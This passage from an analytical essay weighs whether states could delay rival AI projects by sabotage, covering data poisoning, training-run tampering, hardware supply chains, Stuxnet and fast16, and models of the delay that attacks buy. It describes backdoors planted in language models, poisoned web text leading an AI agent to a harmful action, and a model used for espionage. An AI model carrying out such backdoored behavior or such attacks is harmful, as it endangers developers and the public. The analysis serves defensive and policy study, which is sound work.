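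One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which in the largest data set would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This is worrying for anyone who relies on a model, but it would do little to help a state stop a rival from building one. The study planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger, and the models otherwise behaved normally. In a related experiment on a later stage of training, a model with a backdoor did about as well on standard tests as one without. A government with such a flaw in its AI would still have the capable model it wanted, and the saboteur would still have to get the trigger into the model's input.

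The study does not show that a few hundred documents could make a model worse at everything. A model's response to a rare trigger phrase is probably easy to corrupt because nothing else in the training data contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas millions of good documents would contradict a few hundred containing bad mathematics.

The backdoor also might not survive the training that follows the main run. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the October study as showing that it does, but Souly and colleagues say they did not test this and call earlier findings inconclusive. They did test a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

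An outsider also has little control over what a developer collects. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) calls such an attacker's influence "indirect and probabilistic". In its account of the October study, Anthropic judges that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to choose its documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

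### Tampering with the training run

To weaken a model's performance on all tasks, a saboteur needs access to the systems that train it. MAIM's advocates suggest that an intruder could corrupt the weights. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models from hidden tampering, says an intruder could also plant bugs and inefficiencies that slow the work down.

An attacker may be able to interfere with training without breaking into the developer's network, because developers install a lot of outside software. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) showed that a compromised add-on could do this and that ordinary malware scanners did not detect it.

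Developers also keep changing their own code during a run, which makes malicious changes harder to spot. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that engineers at the Chinese company behind TikTok interrupted training jobs 9,582 times over three months to adjust code or data. If a job failed just after such a change, they could not easily tell whether the new code or a faulty machine had caused the failure.

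After a change that should only make training faster, engineers sometimes rerun several earlier steps and check that the results match exactly. If they don't, the engineers can restore the previous version of the code. This check would probably catch sabotage hidden in a speed improvement. It would miss a malicious change that had been there from the start, or one that came with a new training method, which is meant to produce different results.

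Backups limit the damage an intruder can do by deleting a project's work. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every training step while slowing the run by less than 0.9 percent. An intruder who wiped the whole cluster would still have to find the backups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of about 50 experts in July 2025, recommends keeping backups offline and off-site. An intruder could instead replace a checkpoint with an altered copy, and *AI Integrity* recommends digital signatures so that staff can detect this.

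Backups are most useful if staff know when the tampering began. If they discover a malicious change three weeks after it was made but cannot date it, they do not know which checkpoint to trust.

### Whether ordinary failures hide sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect engineers to mistake some sabotage for ordinary failure, because training runs do not repeat exactly and their results are unpredictable. Failure records from large runs support part of this claim.

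Failures are common in large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days of a Meta training run on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 unexpected interruptions in a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips. They estimate that with 100,000 chips, something would fail every 18 minutes.

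Most of these failures are obvious, however, and software handles them, so a saboteur who only crashes machines adds to a problem that developers already manage. During the 54 days covered by the Llama 3 record, Meta's staff had to make a major intervention only three times, and the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. When a failure produces an error message, ByteDance's software typically detects it within about a minute and finds the faulty machine within 15 minutes.

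The 100,000-chip estimate of one failure every 18 minutes shows how much this preparation matters. With Meta's older method, each failure stopped training for up to 10 minutes, leaving 8 productive minutes out of every 18. A newer method cuts the stoppage to 3 minutes. If an attacker doubled the failure rate to one every 9 minutes, training would stop altogether under the older method, but under the newer one it would continue about two-thirds of the time while engineers looked for the cause.

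How much attention a failure attracts also depends on its type. In the 32,000-chip run, faulty memory on the chips caused 155 of the 678 interruptions, and the cooling system caused 2. A few extra memory faults would attract little attention, but a series of cooling failures would stand out.

Errors that do not stop the run are much harder to find. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces wrong results without reporting a problem. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports that the effect can resemble harmless numerical noise or halt the model's progress. A single faulty chip can affect the whole model because all the chips combine their results after each step.

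Salpekar and colleagues classify 37 of Meta's 678 interruptions as silent corruption or other numerical errors. Each took between several hours and several days to investigate. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. The engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind one such fault.

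Silent sabotage might stay hidden for days, and it could stay hidden much longer because failure records contain only the faults that somebody noticed. A hardware fault also tends to recur on the same machine, which makes it easier to trace than an intruder who can move around.

Training runs do not normally repeat exactly, but engineers can make the calculations repeatable by turning off some features that speed them up. Meta has a tool that runs identical training steps on different servers and compares the results to find servers that may be faulty. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used repeatable calculations in the same way to compare healthy machines with faulty ones. Meta's tool tests individual servers, though, and does not check the entire run as it happens.

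*TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that works during training. In tests on two small models, it caught 71 percent of the deliberate errors in one and 63 percent in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. In the first model, it caught 43 percent of errors that affected 10 numbers but 86 percent of those that affected 100,000.

A saboteur who repeats a small error is more likely to be caught. If the detector has a 43 percent chance of catching each error, and the chances are independent, five errors would all escape only about 6 percent of the time. A skilled attacker might do better than this, because the tests used random faults and an attacker could study the detector or switch it off.

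Developers can estimate from smaller runs how quickly a larger model's errors should decline. They would probably investigate a large shortfall, but they might attribute a small one to bad luck or a poor design choice. Training can therefore hide small or brief damage, but probably not damage severe enough to cripple a project. A saboteur with good access could probably make a model slightly worse for a long time or much worse for a few days.

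### Chips, power and cooling

An attacker can also compromise equipment on its way to the data center, before the training run begins. Harris and Harris (2025) examined this risk in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for Gladstone AI, an American AI and national security consultancy. They interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including former intelligence officers, AI researchers and data center executives.

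Some of the parts that could expose an AI project to attack are cheap and obscure. Every server has a small management chip that monitors its temperature, power and memory, and this chip keeps running even when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's supply. An attacker who controlled these chips would have privileged access to the servers at a level below the operating system. The industrial controllers that run power and cooling equipment present a similar risk.

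Harris and Harris also warn that most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that saboteurs could use as a way in. They state that Chinese-made transformers have contained backdoors, but they publish no technical examination to support this. The dependence on Chinese suppliers is easier to establish than the tampering, and Harris and Harris expect replacing those suppliers would take years.

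China has the same fear about American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to the regulator, American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches", and the regulator published no technical proof.

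The Chinese concern has some basis, because some Americans want chips to have related features. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend software that reports a chip's location, to prevent smuggling. Reporting a location is much less drastic than shutting a chip down, but a Chinese official might reasonably ask what a later update could add.

If a government did have a hidden off-switch in a rival's chips, it could probably use it on a large scale only once. The rival would know immediately that something was wrong, search its remaining chips and stop buying from that supplier. The supplier's other foreign customers might do the same. Waiting also has a drawback, because if China suspects that a switch exists, it has another reason to make its own chips.

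Power and cooling are simpler to attack in one respect, because the attacker does not have to understand AI. If the attack only interrupts them, the developer can resume training from a checkpoint once they are restored. To cause lasting harm, the attacker has to damage equipment. In a 2007 test, American engineers showed that this was possible by destroying a 27-ton generator with about 30 lines of code.

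How long the site stays closed then depends on spare parts. Harris and Harris found that many critical data center components had waiting lists of several years. They also describe an attack costing less than $30,000 that could close a $2 billion data center for at least six months. That figure comes from their chapter on physical security and does not cover cyberattacks, so reports of it can mislead.

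### The attacks on record

No state is publicly confirmed to have sabotaged a frontier training run. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for bombing, since a successful covert operation would look like an accident and both governments might prefer to keep a failed one secret. Still, people who call sabotage easy are inferring this from known weaknesses, without a confirmed success to cite.

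In the clearest public case of sabotage inside a major AI company, ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied rumors that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost millions of dollars, and said that its commercial models were unharmed. The company later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that the intern had a grievance over the allocation of computing resources. The accusation rests on ByteDance's own investigation, and nobody has suggested that a foreign government was involved.

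If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee with ordinary access disrupted training at one of China's best-equipped AI companies. The company also identified a suspect, which may be easier with an insider than with a foreign intelligence service because internal systems can record who changed what. The suspect is also within reach of the local courts.

DeepSeek came under attack from outside in January 2025, just after the Chinese AI company had become famous for a model that rivaled American ones at a lower reported cost. On January 27, it said that "large-scale malicious attacks" had forced it to limit new registrations. Researchers at QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, reported floods of junk traffic and attempts to guess passwords. They traced the password attacks to internet addresses in the United States and later identified two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) of a kind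 that criminals rent out.

An American IP address shows where a computer is, but the person controlling it may be anywhere. The botnets could have been used by criminals, pranksters or a government posing as either, and DeepSeek did not name an attacker. The attacks hit its public-facing service, and the company reported no damage to its training. They are evidence that someone could inconvenience DeepSeek's customers, which is much less serious than crippling the project.

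### How well the laboratories protect themselves

Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all of America's leading AI labs. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model weights undetected. The researcher said the flaws went unfixed for months after colleagues reported them. Other interviewees said security had improved over the previous year but still could not withstand an attack by a state.

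Readers cannot check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and many details are redacted. But the experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting similarly thought that many labs protected themselves more like universities or startups than like organizations guarding a national security technology, and that intruders could go unnoticed for a long time. Some of the same people may have informed both reports, so the two may not be fully independent.

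Both reports use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study that lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights. The top three of its five security levels are the ones that matter here:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorists and insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Those hackers' highest-priority operations |

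One expert told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that reaching SL4 would take a massive investment and at least 18 months to two years. On that estimate, a lab that started when their report came out would finish between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The expert thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centers. SL5 is the relevant standard because a rival's attempt to stop a superintelligence project would surely be a highest-priority operation.

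RAND designed the scale around the theft of weights, and Harris and Harris point out that it does not address attacks meant to disable computing equipment. A lab can make theft difficult by limiting outgoing traffic, because a thief has to move an enormous file out, but a saboteur may only need to get a small change in. A lab could therefore protect its weights very well and still leave the controllers on its cooling system exposed.

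Some defenses help against both theft and sabotage. The federation's report recommends isolated networks, approval by two people for sensitive actions, and a check for unauthorized changes each time a model loads. Requiring a second approval would also hinder a malicious intern. Sabotage is easier to recover from than theft, because a lab can restore a damaged model from a backup but cannot take back a stolen one.

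A state could also combine theft with sabotage. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, copy its work, and then quietly sabotage the lab while Chinese companies completed the work. Sabotage would then help China win the race instead of producing the mutual restraint that MAIM's advocates hope for.

Far less is public about the security of Chinese labs. In January 2025, while DeepSeek was under attack, researchers at the American security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open on the internet without a password. It contained users' conversations and secret access keys, and DeepSeek closed it quickly. The incident gives no reason to think that Chinese labs were better protected, though one mistake by a small company may not be typical of the industry.

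### Whether AI hacking favors saboteurs or defenders

AI now does more for hackers than help them do familiar things somewhat better, which was the judgment of the experts who met in July 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which the company's own model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. The models of 2026 are much better than that one at finding and exploiting software flaws.

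Defenders can use the same ability. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender, examines how better AI would change each one, and finds no single answer. Attackers need only one way in and can choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can watch everything that happens on them.

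A leading AI developer is an unusually strong defender by these measures. It can search its own code for flaws with its newest model before anyone outside has access to that model, and it has the money and engineers to fix them, even during a training run. Meta upgraded the firmware and operating systems of its machines throughout the Llama 3 run, which interrupted training at least once a day. Each repair may remove a flaw that a foreign intelligence service was saving for later use.

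The developer's suppliers are in a weaker position. A power company or a maker of cooling controllers may take months to install a fix, if it hears about the flaw at all, so AI that finds flaws in obscure equipment could help a saboteur well before it helps the owner. People are another weak point. Some participants in the July 2025 meeting expected hackers to rely more on impersonation and deception as AI made software harder to break.

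Labs are also giving AI systems access that only trusted employees used to have. Insiders told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI already wrote up to half of their lab's code, and the share has grown since. A saboteur who could manipulate a coding assistant would have something like an insider on every team. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addresses a version of this danger in which poisoned web text leads a finished AI agent to take a harmful action.

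For now, the 2026 models probably help saboteurs more than defenders, because labs and their suppliers started with many unrepaired weaknesses. The advantage should shift toward the developer with the best model if it uses that model to find its own flaws and can persuade its suppliers to fix theirs. That would bear out Mazarr's warning that a leader could use its AI to block sabotage late in the race. The saboteur's best remaining targets would then be the electricity supply, the equipment makers and the staff.

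## How much delay sabotage buys

An attack on a frontier project's power supply, suppliers or staff would delay it, and the attack's value depends on the length of the delay. A rival six months behind gains little by delaying the leader two weeks. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed as open questions how long a state would need to produce its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability. There is no confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run, so the closest evidence comes from state cyberattacks on weapons programs. Beyond that, the delay can only be estimated by calculating how quickly an AI project could replace what it loses.

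### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning aluminum tubes that break easily. President George W. Bush disliked both of his options for stopping this, supporting an Israeli air strike or continuing to negotiate. He told his staff he needed a third option, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). The result was Stuxnet, malware developed mainly by the United States and Israel.

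Preparation took about two years. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article in journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, dates the first preparations to November 2005 and a successful trial in the United States to early 2006. A Dutch mole installed the malware in Iran in the fall of 2007.

The early version of Stuxnet secretly closed valves on some of the centrifuges. It attacked only six of the 18 groups in a section of the plant, which could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013).

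A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors, which were normally set to 1,064 cycles per second. It set them to 1,410, close to the speed at which the tubes fly apart, but only for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed the machines sharply for 50 minutes, then waited another 27 days before repeating the cycle. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that 15 minutes was too short to reach the top speed. A centrifuge running at its normal speed would get to about 1,381, which might or might not break it.

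Stuxnet also switched off the alarms that should have warned of the change in speed. Operators in the control room saw sensor readings that the malware had recorded weeks earlier, during normal operation. According to Aanonsen, the plant's managers concluded that their own staff were making mistakes. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) identifies Stuxnet as the first known malware to hide the changes it made inside an industrial controller.

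In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, which had 8,692 at its peak. Up to 10 percent broke in an ordinary year, so the plant lost about a year's worth in a few months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a likely cause but could not prove it. The centrifuges might instead have come from a badly made batch, and the researchers could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet targeted. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

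### Five weeks or two years

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary. Some officials in the Obama administration believed it had set the program back by 18 months to two years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who analyzed Stuxnet's code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), put the delay at more than two years.

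Skeptics note that Natanz's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when its centrifuges were breaking. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes this rise and reports that Iran quickly installed hundreds of replacement centrifuges despite international sanctions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed and may even have benefited Tehran.

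The two sides partly measure different things. Output can rise and still fall short of what it would have been. In January 2011, The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* reported that only about 60 percent of the installed centrifuges were enriching uranium. Stuxnet may have caused some of that shortfall, but the centrifuges had been unreliable before it arrived.

The broken machines alone cannot account for a two-year delay. If Iran had lost a tenth of its output for a year, it would have fallen about five weeks behind. Any larger estimate depends on indirect effects, such as slower expansion, cautious operation and the time engineers spent chasing faults they did not understand. These effects are plausible, but nobody outside Iran can measure them well. An estimate of a few months seems easier to defend than one of two years, although the public evidence does not rule out the longer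 delay.

Langner thought the attackers intended these indirect effects. In Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, he argued they could have "broken the victim’s neck" but chose "continuous periodical choking instead". He also thought destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have caused a shorter delay. Iran would have known it was under attack and could have started replacing the machines immediately.

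Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. Some of the harm continued after its discovery because, as Zero Day points out, Iranian engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage whenever something malfunctioned. The same could happen at an AI lab, where staff would have reason to suspect an attack behind each of thousands of ordinary failures.

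Like Natanz, an AI data center contains thousands of similar machines, some of which are always breaking. But Iran had one main enrichment plant and had to buy parts under sanctions, whereas the largest American developers use many sites and can order replacements openly. China's developers, which face export controls on advanced chips, are closer to Iran's position. AI developers can also resume training from saved checkpoints.

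About four years passed between the first preparations for Stuxnet and the loss of the 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran was still running the same model of centrifuge at the end. An AI developer would have replaced most of its chips and nearly all of its training code in that time, so an attacker would also have to keep redesigning its weapon.

### North Korea's exploding missiles

In March 2017, the *New York Times* reported that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program so that test launches would fail in their first seconds. By most public counts, seven of North Korea's eight launches of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed in 2016.

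Supporters of the campaign believed it had added several years to the time North Korea needed to build a missile that could reach American cities. Other analysts doubted that it had done much. The Musudan used a difficult engine derived from a Soviet submarine missile, and North Korea launched several in quick succession, leaving little time to fix faults between launches. Some of its other missiles flew well in the same period. The US government never explained how it could have reached the missiles, and an engine explosion caused by bad welding looks much like one caused by sabotage.

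North Korea then switched to a different engine. In July 2017, about 15 months after the first Musudan launch, it successfully tested an intercontinental missile. That date is hard to reconcile with a delay of several years, though American interference may have caused a shorter one. If sabotage contributed to the Musudan's failures, it may even have helped persuade North Korea to abandon a poor design.

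An AI developer could respond in the same way, by giving up on a troublesome training method and trying another. It would also learn faster than North Korea's engineers did, because a large lab can run many small experiments in a day, while they had eight launches to study in a year. The saboteur would know less about the results, since foreign satellites and radar can detect a missile explosion but not a disappointing training run, which the developer has no reason to announce.

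### Fast16 and the corrupted calculations

Stuxnet broke machines, but fast16, malware from the same period, altered the results of calculations. That makes it the closest known precedent for corrupting a training run.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) first described the malware publicly in April 2026, although its core parts date from 2005. SentinelOne's researchers had found a sample in 2019 and needed AI to help work out what it did. A month after SentinelOne's report, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and other violent events.

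Fast16 left nearly all of those simulations alone and acted only when an engineer was simulating high explosives and the density of the material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Ordinary uranium has a density of about 19, and it reaches 30 only when explosives crush it, as they do in one type of nuclear bomb. From that point, the malware reduced the pressure the program reported. The reduction grew as the density rose, so the results did not jump. An engineer would probably have concluded that the explosives were too weak, and might have spent months correcting a design that had nothing wrong with it.

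The usual way to check a strange result is to run the calculation again on another computer. Fast16 copied itself across the local network, so the other computer would produce the same error.

Symantec established what fast16 was built to do, but it is less certain whether the malware delayed anyone. It contained instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added instructions for an older version after those for a newer one. One explanation is that the victims noticed something odd and went back to the earlier software, and the attackers followed them. If so, the sabotage disrupted their work, but the victims did not fully trust the false results.

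Physicist David Albright, who also studied the damage at Natanz, told Zero Day that the sabotage would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale. He is confident that the target was Iran, though he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the surviving copy of fast16 was compiled. Albright believes that computer simulations continued on a small scale, but if they did not, there may have been little work left to delay.

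SentinelOne calls fast16 a "harbinger" of attacks on very expensive computing work. Like the work fast16 targeted, AI training involves long calculations that people cannot check by hand, and an attacker benefits if the victim blames its own design. But fast16 targeted high-precision software, in which a small error matters. AI training mostly uses low-precision arithmetic and continually corrects the model against new data, so it can absorb many small errors. A developer can also test a half-trained model by giving it problems to solve, whereas Iran's engineers could not check their simulation by exploding a bomb.

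A lab's small experiments may be more vulnerable to sabotage than its main training run. Before a large run, researchers compare many possible methods on small models, and a difference of 1 or 2 percent can decide which one they use. If a saboteur altered a few of these comparisons, the lab might reject its best ideas and build its next model around worse ones. Reloading an earlier checkpoint of that model would not fix the mistake. But the attacker would need to know which comparisons mattered, and researchers often repeat the important ones at a larger scale.

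### Replacing destroyed compute

Natanz recovered partly because Iran was still installing new centrifuges. AI developers are adding chips much faster, which limits how long even an enormous loss of hardware can delay them.

Suppose that a country's stock of AI compute triples every year, and call today's stock 1. After *t* years, the stock would be 3<sup>*t*</sup>. Now suppose that an attack destroys 90 percent of today's stock while every planned delivery still arrives on time. The stock after *t* years is then 3<sup>*t*</sup> − 0.9, and it returns to today's level when

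$$3^t - 0.9 = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3} \approx 0.58 \text{ years}$$

The country needs about seven months to get back to where it was. But a developer racing to superintelligence cares more about where it is going. If it needs ten times today's compute, it would have reached that level in about 2.1 years without the attack. With the attack, it has to wait until 3<sup>*t*</sup> equals 10.9 rather than 10, and the difference is

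$$\frac{\ln 10.9 - \ln 10}{\ln 3} = \frac{\ln 1.09}{\ln 3} \approx 0.078 \text{ years}$$

or about four weeks. Nearly all the chips it needs did not exist on the day of the attack.

The result changes a great deal if deliveries slow down.

| Yearly growth before the attack | What the attack does | Time to regain today's stock | Delay in reaching ten times today's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | Destroys 90% of the stock | 7 months | 4 weeks |
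| Rises by half | Destroys 90% of the stock | 19 months | 11 weeks |
| Triples | Halves all later deliveries | No loss to regain | 7 months |
| Triples | Does both | 11 months | 8 months |

Halving deliveries sets the project back seven times as much as destroying nine-tenths of the chips it already has, because most of the compute it plans to use has yet to arrive. For the same reason, attacks on suppliers are attractive early but much less so later, once the chips are in the data center.

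The four-week figure understates the harm in one way. A project needs compute throughout those two years, to run experiments as well as to train the final model. If progress depends on the total computing done so far, the same attack delays the project by about ten weeks.

Cyber sabotage would rarely do as much damage as in the example. Malware that wipes a server leaves its chips intact. Destroying 90 percent of a country's AI chips by hacking would require access to almost every major site at once and a way to physically ruin the hardware.

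The assumption that chip deliveries continue favors the defender. If saboteurs destroyed large power transformers that take years to replace, they could keep both new and existing chips from running, so electrical equipment may be a better target than the chips. Even then, developers could send some deliveries to other sites.

### Rewinding a corrupted run

Corrupting a training run delays the victim by making some of the work worthless, while leaving the hardware intact. Suppose an intruder begins to corrupt a run on day 30 and staff discover it on day 90. If a clean checkpoint from day 30 survives, they have lost 60 days of training, plus the time it takes to find the cause and remove the intruder. If that takes ten days, the total delay is 70 days.

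If the staff can't tell when the corruption began, they may have to restart from scratch, losing 90 days of training and the ten days of diagnosis. If they had noticed the problem after two days instead of 60, they would have lost 12 days, including diagnosis. The delay therefore depends more on the developer's ability to notice and date the damage than on how badly the intruder corrupted the weights.

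Several things could shorten the delay. The chips can do other work while engineers investigate. A developer that had added 25 percent more chips since day 30 could repeat the lost 60 days of training in 48 days. A company with several large runs under way may lose only one of them.

The delay could be longer if nobody discovers the corruption until after the run has finished, because the developer may release a weak model or design the next one around false conclusions. The developer may also decide to inspect every other project before trusting any of them, which could easily take longer than ten days.

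If each successful attack set a project back 70 days, a saboteur would need more than five of them to delay it by a year. After the first discovery, the project's staff would know what to look for. Stuxnet's makers were able to attack repeatedly because their victims did not know they were under attack. An AI developer that found clear signs of tampering on day 90 would probably close the route the intruder had used.

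### A model of destroyed data centers

A 2026 model gives the most detailed public estimate of how long an attack on compute could delay superintelligence. It covers missiles and other physical destruction rather than cyber sabotage, and it assumes the defender keeps building data centers after the attack. Both points limit how well its results apply to hacking, but the results provide a check on the arithmetic above using a more realistic picture of AI progress.

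The model measures a project by its "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computing for the same result, effective compute doubles. The defender has two goals in the model, building an AI system that surpasses human AI researchers and building a superintelligence, and each requires an estimated amount of effective compute.

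The estimates of future chip supply come from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, combined with data from the research group Epoch AI on the size and location of computing clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. The author reduces this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access. A separate model, from the AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly algorithms improve. Because researchers need chips for their experiments, losing compute also slows this improvement.

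The author then removed compute from the forecast in several ways and measured how much later the defender reached each goal.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal strikes on data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay, because new chips soon outweigh the loss |
| Minimal strikes on the supply chain | The few factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
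| Medium strikes | Both data centers and factories | Not much more delay at the peak, but attacks stay useful until later in the race |
| Maximal strikes | Both, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | Far more delay than a single round of attacks |

Chip factories matter for the same reason deliveries do in the simpler example. Fewer than a dozen or so factories operate at the frontier, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. But such an attack works best before anyone has built a very powerful AI, when leaders have the least evidence that the danger justifies it. By the time they have that evidence, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

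The defender can also recover by changing who uses its compute. In the model, a government responds to an attack by giving nine-tenths of surviving and future chips to the leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of medium strikes. After a weaker attack on the supply chain, the leading laboratory can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might therefore speed it up, by alarming the US government into concentrating compute in this way.

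The author estimates that extensive attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack during the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of three years at most. The author concludes that such strikes bring "delay, not denial", because a determined government would eventually succeed even after attacks on several dozen sites. Attacks on that scale would also carry an obvious risk of retaliation.

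These numbers depend on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. Private investors might refuse to pay for data centers that a foreign power was likely to bomb, and the delay would be longer if the government did not replace their money. Political leaders might also lose their nerve. Another assumption is that AI will increasingly automate AI research, so algorithms keep improving on the surviving hardware. If that feedback is weaker than assumed, both the race and the recovery would be slower.

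The findings on data centers suggest that hacking them would cause little delay. If physically destroying most of a country's AI compute sets it back only slightly, switching the same machines off for a few weeks should set it back less. A cyber campaign against chip factories looks more promising, since a modern factory depends on computers at every step. But malware that stops production for a month would still cause much less delay than a missile strike that stops it for years.

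The model leaves out the advantage a hacker gains from secrecy. A government hands its compute to one laboratory because it knows it has been attacked. If it blames bad luck or poor engineering instead, it has no reason to concentrate its compute, and the saboteur may be able to continue. Persistence works in the model, and Langner thought it had worked at Natanz. The most effective cyber campaign against an AI project might likewise be a long series of small setbacks that nobody recognizes as an attack, although the saboteur would have to keep its access as the developer's code and equipment changed.

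The value of a delay depends on what the saboteur does with it. If a country six months behind delayed the leader by 70 days, it would still be almost four months behind. The same 70 days might be enough to finish a negotiation that was already close to agreement. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers wanted time to bring Iran back to negotiations, but the interim agreement that froze parts of Iran's program came only in November 2013, more than three years after the malware was discovered. By then, the stockpile was almost ten times as large as in 2008.

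## Whether a state could tell when to act

A saboteur who can only delay a rival has to choose the moment carefully. A delay of a few weeks achieves little if it comes years too early, and nothing if the rival already has superintelligence. To time an attack well, a government would need to know where the project is, how capable its models are, how fast they are improving and what they are for.

A rival AI program's location is easier to learn than its capabilities, rate of improvement or purpose, because a large data center takes a long time to build and gives off a lot of heat. Anyone can test a released model, but judging an unreleased one requires a spy or a leak from an employee. Estimating the rate of improvement requires repeating the same measurements over months or years. It may be impossible to learn what a model is for, since the same model can write ordinary software or a cyberweapon,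 and its owner may not have decided how to use it.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

In an AI Frontiers article on this problem, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a state could make. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States would then sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Alternatively, American spies might miss a powerful new model design, so nobody would act and China would get superintelligence first. Demanding more evidence before acting makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, and demanding less does the reverse.

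Arnold expects both mistakes, partly because governments watch chips, compute and data centers, which are visible, and can miss progress that comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

An agency that only counted chips could miss much of a rival's progress, because satellite photographs would not show improvements in data or model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same chips did about 44 times as much useful work in 2025 as in 2019. The experiment used small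 models and fairly easy tests, so the figure for frontier models could be quite different.

The work is also scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some at several sites. He thinks China can track its rival's progress more easily, because American labs have poor security and the Chinese state can watch its own people more closely. The United States can learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish, but nothing about the ones they keep private.

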